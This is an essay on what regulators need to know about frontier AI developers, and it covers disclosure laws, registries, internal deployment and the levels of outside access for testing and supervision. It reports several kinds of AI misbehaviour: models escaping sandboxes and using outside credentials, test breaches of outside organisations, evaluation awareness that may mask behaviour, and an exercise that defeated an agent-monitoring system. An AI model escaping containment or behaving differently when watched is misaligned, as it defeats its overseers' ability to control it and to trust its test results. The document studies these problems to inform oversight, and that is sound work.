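# What regulators need to know about frontier AI developers: technical, economic and legal information

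## What developers know and regulators do not

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. US state, national and European Union regulators rely largely on information that these companies hold. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments, the public and most academic scientists know little about how companies build these systems, or how the systems behave, beyond what the companies have volunteered. This slightly overstates the problem, because California and the European Union now require some disclosure by law, but only the companies have most of the information.

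Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant to a dealing that the other cannot easily find out. Every regulator faces some of it. A drug company, for example, sees its trial results before the medicines agency does. But outsiders can usually learn about a product in other ways. As Hadfield points out, a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it with the help of public science, and a patent obliges the inventor to explain how the invention works. Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, rather than patents, protect the most advanced AI models, and no university laboratory can rebuild the largest ones to see why they turned out as they did.

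### One model, from financing to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its history shows where the records lie.

A developer commits money early, because it has to reserve specialised chips and data centres years before it needs them. The developer and the other parties to each deal hold copies of the records, which are loan agreements, share registers and supply contracts. Outsiders got their first detailed view of Anthropic's records on October 26, 2026, when the company published its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had held a confidential draft since June 1, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the time. The SEC received this information without asking for it, but only because Anthropic chose to list its shares. OpenAI has put off its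 listing until 2027. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than an SEC filing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors.

Even a prospectus covers only one company's side of its deals. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes arrangements in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backstops the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of the filing. Anthropic is not the borrower in either deal, so other firms hold the loan documents.

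Next the developer gathers text, images and computer code as training data. Its staff keep lists of sources, licences and filtering rules, but very little of this becomes public. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5 in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* listed the training data, training methods, architecture and model size as undisclosed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in Anthropic's summary of training for the November model. A regulator that wanted the lists would have to ask for them.

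Pretraining is the long first run, in which a model learns to predict its training data. The run sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and also produces logs of computing use and intermediate copies of the model. The developer holds all of these, and a cloud company that rents out the machines can see roughly how much computing its customer uses. Even the date of a run is private until someone announces it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, as reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus, a document written for investors, that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals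 about its soaring revenues* (2026).

After pretraining, the developer turns the model into a product, mostly by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. This training produces practice environments, scoring rules and very large numbers of transcripts. An engineer would first notice unwanted behavior in the transcripts. Anthropic used monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts to judge the risks of Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Unless regulators ask for more, they receive only the company's account of this material.

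That account appears in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. System cards can include results that reflect badly on the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a sister model, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Still, the company chooses most of the tests and writes up the results. Outsiders check part of the work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the private evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its results do not apply exactly to the released model.

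By then the developer may already be using the model itself. Internal deployment means any use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it. The records of it are usage logs, monitoring alerts and the reviews that precede each internal launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review process and the monitoring, and includes notes on unreleased models and redactions, but the logs stay in the company. They matter because a developer's most capable model may not be the one it sells, and an authority that watched only product launches would miss a model used only internally. METR has estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and thezvi notes that this estimate concerns a different internal model from the one behind Mythos 5.2.

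Developers make a good deal public at release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, at $8 per million input tokens (tokens are the small units of text a model reads). Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic keeps the records of who has access, what they ask for and what the safeguards block. It reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous Fable in early testing, and that its safeguards are just as robust. A regulator with an ordinary account could probe the robustness claim by trying to get past the safeguards, but it would need Anthropic's logs to check the 55% figure.

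### Three kinds of information

"The World States Cannot See", the opening chapter of *Why Sovereignty No Longer Compiles*, divides what an overseer needs into technical information, economic information and the ability to put a system's behaviour into legal categories. The division is useful because each missing part causes a different decision to fail. The chapter is sceptical about what more disclosure could achieve.

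Technical information covers a model's design, training data, computing use, capabilities, safeguards and failures. Without it, nobody can judge whether a release is safe. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over safety concerns. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, it lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers, which are filters that block more cybersecurity tasks. Officials had to judge what the models could do and then whether the filters worked, and Anthropic's financial accounts would not have helped them with either.

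Economic information covers revenue, valuation, funding, ownership, contracts and market position. A regulator cannot get it by testing a model, but needs it to judge whether a developer's failure would harm creditors and customers. Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that if growth arrived a year later than a developer had planned for, "then you go bankrupt". If Anthropic failed, how far the damage spread would depend on which payments it owes whether or not it uses the computing capacity, who has guaranteed the chip loans, and how easily the nearly 12,000 organisations that each spend at least $100,000 a year with it could switch to another provider.

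Legal classification means deciding which category of a law, such as "critical safety incident", a system or an event falls under. It determines whether a developer had to report an event. During 2026, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their models had breached outside organisations from test environments that should have been sealed off from the internet. If a statute requires notice of critical safety incidents, it may be unclear whether a break-in during a test counts when the model was not yet on sale, or when it read some files but damaged nothing. Even if a regulator has the full technical log, someone must still decide whether the events fit the statute's wording. The log must also include the facts needed for that decision, such as what the model was instructed to do, whose computers it entered and what harm followed. An engineer who designs a log to find bugs may not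 think to record all of them.

### What nobody knows until someone tests

The problem described so far is that developers have knowledge that regulators need but lack. AI adds a second problem, which is that even developers may not have this knowledge, because it may not exist anywhere.

Hadfield contrasts large AI models with an aircraft's autopilot. Programmers wrote the autopilot's rules, so engineers can predict how it behaves and trace a failure to particular lines of code. In a large AI model, a computer has found the rules by trial and error, and the result runs to hundreds of billions of steps that people cannot currently read. In one of her examples, researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to advise users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. No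 filing duty could have revealed this beforehand, because no document described it and someone had to run the experiment to find it.

The same is true of more ordinary facts. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A regulator that demanded every document about Mythos 5 before this test would not have found the 39% figure, because no one had measured it yet.

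Testing does not settle the matter either. Both forms of the new model remarked more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be under evaluation, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore have occurred because the model behaves better when it detects a test, and the published figures cannot rule this out.

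Developers can be surprised by their own models too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It has also warned investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A regulator with every file Anthropic has would still face these uncertainties.

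### Disclosure, access and understanding

People who call for "transparency" may have any of four things in mind, and a regulator can have one of them without the others.

Developers can report information confidentially to an authority instead of publishing it, as Anthropic did with its draft prospectus for nearly five months. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers confidentially register their most advanced models with the government. Developers would report the computing power and data used in training, the number of weights, the sources of the data, the tests they had run and what they knew of the model's capabilities and risks. Toner and Fist, who drew on workshops with academics, industry and civil society, endorsed a similar list. They would let the regulator decide how much of it to publish, because publication can give away valuable designs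 or show attackers how a company protects itself. Neither proposal solves the second problem, because a registry collects what developers already know. Toner and Fist therefore worry about developers "grading their own homework" and want government to build its own testing expertise.

Testing a model differs from asking for records because it can produce facts that no developer has written down. With black-box access, an outsider can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is enough to measure how often it helps with a dangerous request. With white-box access, an outsider can also examine or run experiments on the model's weights and internal computations to look for the causes of its behaviour. Neither type of access shows who financed the model or what the developer's own staff use it for, so regulators still have to ask for records of those.

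A regulator can have information about a developer without understanding it. *Why Sovereignty No Longer Compiles* warns that "sight is not the same as comprehension": a regulator could possess a model's weights in full and still be unable to explain a single answer. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, offers some insight, and Anthropic counts it among its evidence on Mythos 5.2. Financial information can also be hard to interpret. Reporters working from Anthropic's prospectus put its computing commitments at $417 billion, counting agreements made since the end of 2025, and at up to $807 billion, counting deals that are still conditional. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the total for seven contracts at $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%. A week later the company amended the filing, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens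 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the total there at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. These figures need not conflict, since each counts something different, but an official assessing whether Anthropic could survive a bad year would have to work out which one to use.

There are four main views on what regulators should be able to see. The first is that the law should require developers to disclose information and the state should check it. The second is that officials should test, inspect and supervise developers continuously. The third is that regulators should focus first on money, ownership and market power. The fourth is that regulators should ask for less information, or leave others to examine it. People who hold these views disagree on five questions: whether outside access reveals what developers do not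 report, what disclosure rules have produced so far, what anyone can learn about valuation, capital flows and concentration, whether system behaviour fits the categories the law uses, and whether public agencies can obtain, protect and use the information.

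## The case for mandatory disclosure checked by the state

People who favour mandatory disclosure accept that developers will know more about their models than officials do. They would require each company to write down what it has found and what it intends to do about it, and would penalise false statements. This would give officials a written record to hold the company to, without requiring them to design the safety tests or approve each release. Three US states and the European Union now have laws of this kind.

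### From a veto to three state laws

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put broader safety duties on frontier developers. He asked Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who each led a research institution, to help the state find another approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's approach, "trust but verify", the following June. Under this approach, the state relies on developers, who have the expertise, to describe their models' risks and safeguards, but gives outsiders ways to check those descriptions. The group wanted required publication, as well as legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing and for independent researchers who test models.

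Much of the evidence offered for mandatory disclosure comes from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harm. When regulators first required a warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, the industry successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line. Lawsuits revealed what the companies had known, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. In the oil industry, researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

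Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases still show that a company can hold important evidence of harm for decades without sharing it. They are weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have solved the problem. Independent scientists had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the industry still kept the public in doubt. Bommasani and colleagues also consider transparency necessary but insufficient, which is why they combine it with verification.

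They also expect officials to use the information in ordinary government work. An agency that buys AI services needs it to choose a supplier. A legislature can use it to judge whether developers already manage a risk well enough without a further rule, and an enforcement office with few staff can use it to decide which company to look at first.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature justified mandatory disclosure by finding that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks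 voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

New York narrowed its bill in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December closely follows SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois legislators then borrowed elements of both laws for SB 315, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. This consensus is about what can pass, since disclosure requirements survived in both California and New York while stricter provisions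 failed.

### Why companies do not simply volunteer

There is a credible economic argument that these laws should be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981 for markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

Suppose that developers' safety quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers will pay more for a safer model. If no developer publishes its score, customers rate each one at the average, 50. Every developer above 50 therefore gains by publishing. Once customers notice that only developers below 50 are silent, they rate those developers at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too, which lowers the average among those still silent to 12.5. After five rounds, only developers scoring below about 3 are silent. Economists call this process unraveling, and it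 happens because customers treat silence as a sign of low safety quality.

Before the state laws, this unravelling had not led AI developers to disclose fully. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for a model's effects once people were using it. The index relies on reports the developers submitted themselves.

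One explanation is that customers cannot check the claims. If a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90 and nobody can tell, customers will learn to ignore every claim, and a developer that deserves 90 will again be rated 50. A penalty for false statements can fix this if someone has a realistic chance of discovering the lie and the penalty exceeds what the developer gains by lying.

Even truthful disclosure can hurt a developer, because competitors may learn from it and injured people may use it in court. Suppose the harm from publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 would then come out at 10, which is also the average for silent developers between 0 and 20, so it gains nothing by publishing and unraveling stops there. If the harm rises to 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody publishes. In reality, liability costs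 would fall most heavily on the developers with the worst results, because plaintiffs can use records showing that a company knew of a danger. The developers that a regulator most needs to hear from therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent.

The argument also depends on every developer knowing its score, but many facts about an AI model are unknown until someone runs a test. Suppose that half the developers have never tested and customers cannot tell which half. A developer that tested and scored 30 can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Developers that tested and scored below about 41 stay silent, and customers rate every silent developer at about 41, the average for the whole silent group. A developer that expects a bad result may also prefer not to test. A disclosure law that covers only existing results would not remove this incentive, so the law also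 has to cover which tests the company ran.

Finally, customers may not pay much for the kind of safety that concerns legislators. A business choosing a coding assistant cares whether the model deletes its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Unraveling depends on a reward for high scores, and here the reward is small even if disclosure is free and everyone can verify it. This seems a better argument for mandatory disclosure than the tobacco comparison, because it holds even if no one has acted in bad faith.

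Bommasani and colleagues are more optimistic about markets, and expect verified disclosure to start a "race to the top" and reduce the legal exposure of companies with good practices. This is plausible for a developer that scores near 90. But companies with suspect practices will not volunteer, because disclosure would, as the paper acknowledges, expose them to more lawsuits.

### What the laws require

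SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that sets out the severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. The developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set the danger thresholds, but a developer breaks the law if it ignores a threshold it has published.

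With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The law leaves part of the gap in the economic example open, because the developer's own framework determines which assessments it carries out, so a company can still choose undemanding tests as long as it does so publicly.

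The table compares SB 53 with the other laws. The EU AI Act's rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and impose heavier duties on the most capable of them.

| Law | What developers publish | What they tell officials | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, with any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days; transparency report by the time of release | Office of Emergency Services: summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days. A suitable authority: incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
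| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report | New office in the Department of Financial Services: registration; periodic reports on internal use; safety incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Independent audits of developers |
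| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties in force since August 2025 | Summary of training data | AI Office: technical documentation on request. For the most capable models: notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, and serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though Illinois differs in requiring audits. The states differ more from the EU than from one another. California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign send their framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's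 AI regulator. The Act also requires developers to give technical information to firms that build products on their models. Under the state laws, those firms mostly have to rely on public information. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. To prove that a statement was false, the Attorney General needs evidence from inside the company, but the law gives officials no right to inspect developers. It does prohibit developers from silencing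 or punishing covered employees who report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law relies mainly on these employees for verification.

California's fines are small relative to developers' revenue. The state defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, whereas a 3% fine under the EU rules would be $600 million. The European Commission can also fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. California's penalty applies to each violation, so repeated false statements increase the total fine, and a publicly traded developer might also face claims from investors it misled. Even so, if a false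 statement helped a company release a profitable model a month early, the state penalty alone would not deter it.

Rules on training data predate SB 53 and cover many more companies. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their websites. They must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, whether copyright protects any of the material, whether they bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, and when they collected it. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no penalty clause of its own. The EU's template requires more detail about material copied from the web. Developers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each, name the main public datasets, and state whether they used customers' data or text written by other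 models.

This information serves several kinds of regulator. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, an exclusive licence for valuable data can weaken competition, while records of where data came from help investigators find illegal images, deliberately corrupted material or books used without consent. But AB 2013 and the EU template require only summaries. A copyright owner can learn from a summary that a developer copied a particular website, but not whether the model was trained on a particular article.

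### Registers, internal models and a federal proposal

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, rather than to settle what government should know, at a time when acting early could lock in bad rules and waiting could lead to serious harm. It concludes that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Other proposals address some of these needs.

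The oldest of these proposals is Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's 2023 plan for a confidential registry of advanced models. Hadfield explains that they set the initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the state lacked knowledge of models beyond that size, and that they did not claim danger began there. Developers would not have to pass any test to register, but they would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries.

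The proposal is unusual because it places a duty on buyers. Employers in the United States must check that a new employee may legally work there, and under the registry, businesses that buy a model or its services would similarly have to check that it was registered. This would enlist thousands of customers in enforcement, and it would reach foreign developers, who would lose their commercial market if they failed to register. It would also let the government halt a model's use. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet looked for, officials could suspend a registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield acknowledges that this needs technical work, since a customer's software might have to confirm a model's status every time it sent a request. This power also makes the registry less modest than it first appears. Besides collecting facts,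 officials could take a product off the market, and the law would need to say when they could do so.

New York now has a narrower version of Hadfield's registry. Under the state's RAISE Act, developers must register from November 2026, before the main duties begin in January (WXXI News, October 2026). The state's portal registers companies, while Hadfield's registry would cover individual models, so officials can use the portal to find out whom to contact but not to shut off a particular system.

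Models that developers use internally present a different difficulty, because no customer sees them. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about these models to disclose. They propose questions in four categories:

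- **Capabilities:** how the internal model relates to the ones on sale, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks it performs, whether it works for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which monitoring systems watch the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool them.
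- **Governance:** who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

The questions about usage may be the most useful to a regulator. A model that writes code for a person to check poses a limited risk. If the same model changes the training of its successor and nobody reviews most of the changes, an error or a hidden flaw could pass into later models. A regulator could not tell which way the company was using the model from a safety framework that describes its general approach.

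In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law that would require developers to answer some of these questions in regular filings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the plan's timing to the new federal task force under Jay Clayton, which is working out the government's relationship with developers. The plan borrows from securities law, which requires listed companies to report every quarter and announce major events within days. Developers would file quarterly figures on how far they had automated their AI research and report any material change within four business days.

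ARI wants figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI-produced work that a human examined. Companies could add their own estimates of how many hours of researchers' time AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human supervision was meaningful, which depends partly on whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge what the AI produces. For example, an engineer who approves thousands of changes a day is formally supervising the AI but may be checking almost none of its work.

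Under the plan, regulators could penalise a developer for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. The plan would also protect a company that corrected its own errors in good faith. These protections lower the disclosure cost that stops unraveling in the 0-to-100 example, but they do not remove it, because ARI would give developers no immunity under state law, and an injured person could still sue over the conduct that a filing described.

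A company can meet its duties under SB 53 by publishing a weak safety framework and following it. Unlike the state laws, ARI's proposal would also have the federal government set minimum standards for the content of frameworks, and government examiners would check whether developers met them. This would make disclosure part of supervision, and some supporters of disclosure would not go that far.

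### Trade secrets and burden

Critics object that disclosure would reveal a developer's methods to its competitors. Proponents reply that different readers should receive different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has several authors from Google DeepMind, proposes one such scheme. Only government would receive information about how a company builds its models, including current and planned training runs. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to take part.

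Charnock and colleagues divide information about internal models in a similar way. The public might learn that a company uses a model to write code and produce training data, while a regulator would learn where in the training process the model was used. If even the name of a model family could reveal business plans, the developer could tell officials at once and the public after a short delay. Hadfield compares such disclosure to tax, where the authorities see commercial details that nobody expects them to publish.

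SB 53 already works on this principle. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need may read the summaries.

Tiers do not solve every case. Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safety measure and a valuable capability, so it could belong in either group. Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement can spare a company embarrassment if a regulator finds its practices alarming, but they think the company benefits from hearing about the problem early. A company with something to hide may disagree, but embarrassment is not a good reason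 to excuse it from reporting. Publication raises a more serious worry, because news that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have the company share such figures only with its regulator and trusted outsiders.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce most of this information for their own use, so the added cost of compliance is mainly the cost of reporting it. They also argue that industry practice is still so immature that developers can disclose much more with little or no harm to secrecy or innovation. This was a reasonable judgement in 2025, when index scores were as low as 15%. It becomes less convincing with each new requirement, because the easy disclosures come first. ARI's figures on human review, for example, might require a developer to measure something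 it does not currently track. SB 53 limits the burden on smaller companies by requiring frontier developers below the revenue threshold to include only basic facts in their transparency reports, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

Duplication is harder to defend. A single accident could require a notice to New York within 72 hours, another to California within 15 days and a third to the EU, each with its own form and definition of a reportable incident. Bommasani and colleagues urged states to harmonise their rules for this reason. ARI proposes that compliance with federal law should satisfy any state requirement that covers the same conduct and is no more protective. States could still demand more. This would reduce the number of forms, but developers would still have to work out which state rules went beyond the federal ones.

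## The case for testing, inspection and continuous supervision

Disclosure laws let developers choose most of the tests they report. A developer that never ran a test like Anthropic's sandbox scenarios would have no such results to disclose, and its transparency report could still be truthful. Some people therefore want officials or independent evaluators to run their own checks.

Supporters of this view also distrust fixed questions. A developer that knows it must report its model's score on a particular biology test can train the model to refuse that test's questions without making it much safer. An official who can write new questions is harder to prepare for. A developer can also start using a new model internally at any time, including between scheduled reports.

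The most ambitious version of this view is supervision, in which officials oversee developers continuously and have an ongoing right to information and discretion over how to exercise it. Other versions rely on occasional tests or private auditors.

### Six levels of access

How much an outsider can find out depends on what the company lets them see. The table lists the kinds of access from least to most revealing.

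| Level of access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Who approved a launch, and on what evidence? | How does the model behave in a situation that nobody has tested? | Leaks of business plans and known weaknesses |
| Black-box tests | How often does the model help with a given dangerous request? | Does a refusal mean that the model lacks the ability? | Stolen logins to unreleased models |
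| Tests with safeguards removed | What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? | How hard is it to get past them? | Stolen logins to a model that refuses nothing |
| Training data and logs | Did the model misbehave during training or internal use? | What would it do in conditions that the logs do not cover? | Exposure of personal data and training methods |
| White-box access | Does the model behave differently when researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test? | Do staff use the model in the way the company claims? | Theft of the weights |
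| Continuing presence | Do managers relax a safeguard when a launch is running late? | What do staff agree in private? | A few outsiders who know a great deal, and whom spies may target |

The order is approximate, since an outsider can have a higher level without all the lower ones. For example, METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now has a continuing presence at Anthropic but cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

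Reviews of risk reports mostly use documents and interviews. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal material from Anthropic, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill and a survey of how staff use the models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right not to publish this evidence. Readers of the review therefore know that METR saw more evidence than they did, but can't tell from it whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

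Anyone with an account can run black-box tests on a released model, and the UK AI Security Institute and several private evaluators run them before release. The version these evaluators receive matters. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that ARC never had the final model. ARC would also have needed to do its own fine-tuning (further training) to judge the risks reliably.

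Developers have given the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of some models with safeguards removed or weakened. Access to logs is newer. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In October METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

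Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are published, but the developers of the leading closed models rarely grant it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The bill would also create a new target for thieves. A developer can cancel a stolen login, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Officials could reduce this risk by examining weights on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy. Lower levels of access also need strong protection. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes limiting most logins to approved devices, checking that each request to a model is authorised,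 and letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Researchers have compared some of these levels of access experimentally. The case for supervision also depends on what officials may do with their findings.

### How supervision would work

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. His model is the bank supervisor, who can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate a product before it goes on sale and require changes.

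Wills would start with a statute that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safeguards and test results. If a report worried the supervisors, they could request more detail or observe internal meetings. At first they would mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

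Testing, inspection and continuous supervision suit a risk whose size nobody knows. If a legislature writes detailed rules now, it may choose the wrong ones, but if it waits, it may have no officials who understand the technology when it needs them. Supervisors can learn about the technology first and intervene later. They can also find out about new capabilities before the public does and see how a company uses its own models.

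Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. The first condition is the hardest to establish for AI. California's disclosure law has been in force only since January 2026, so a sceptic could reasonably say that nobody has yet shown disclosure to be insufficient.

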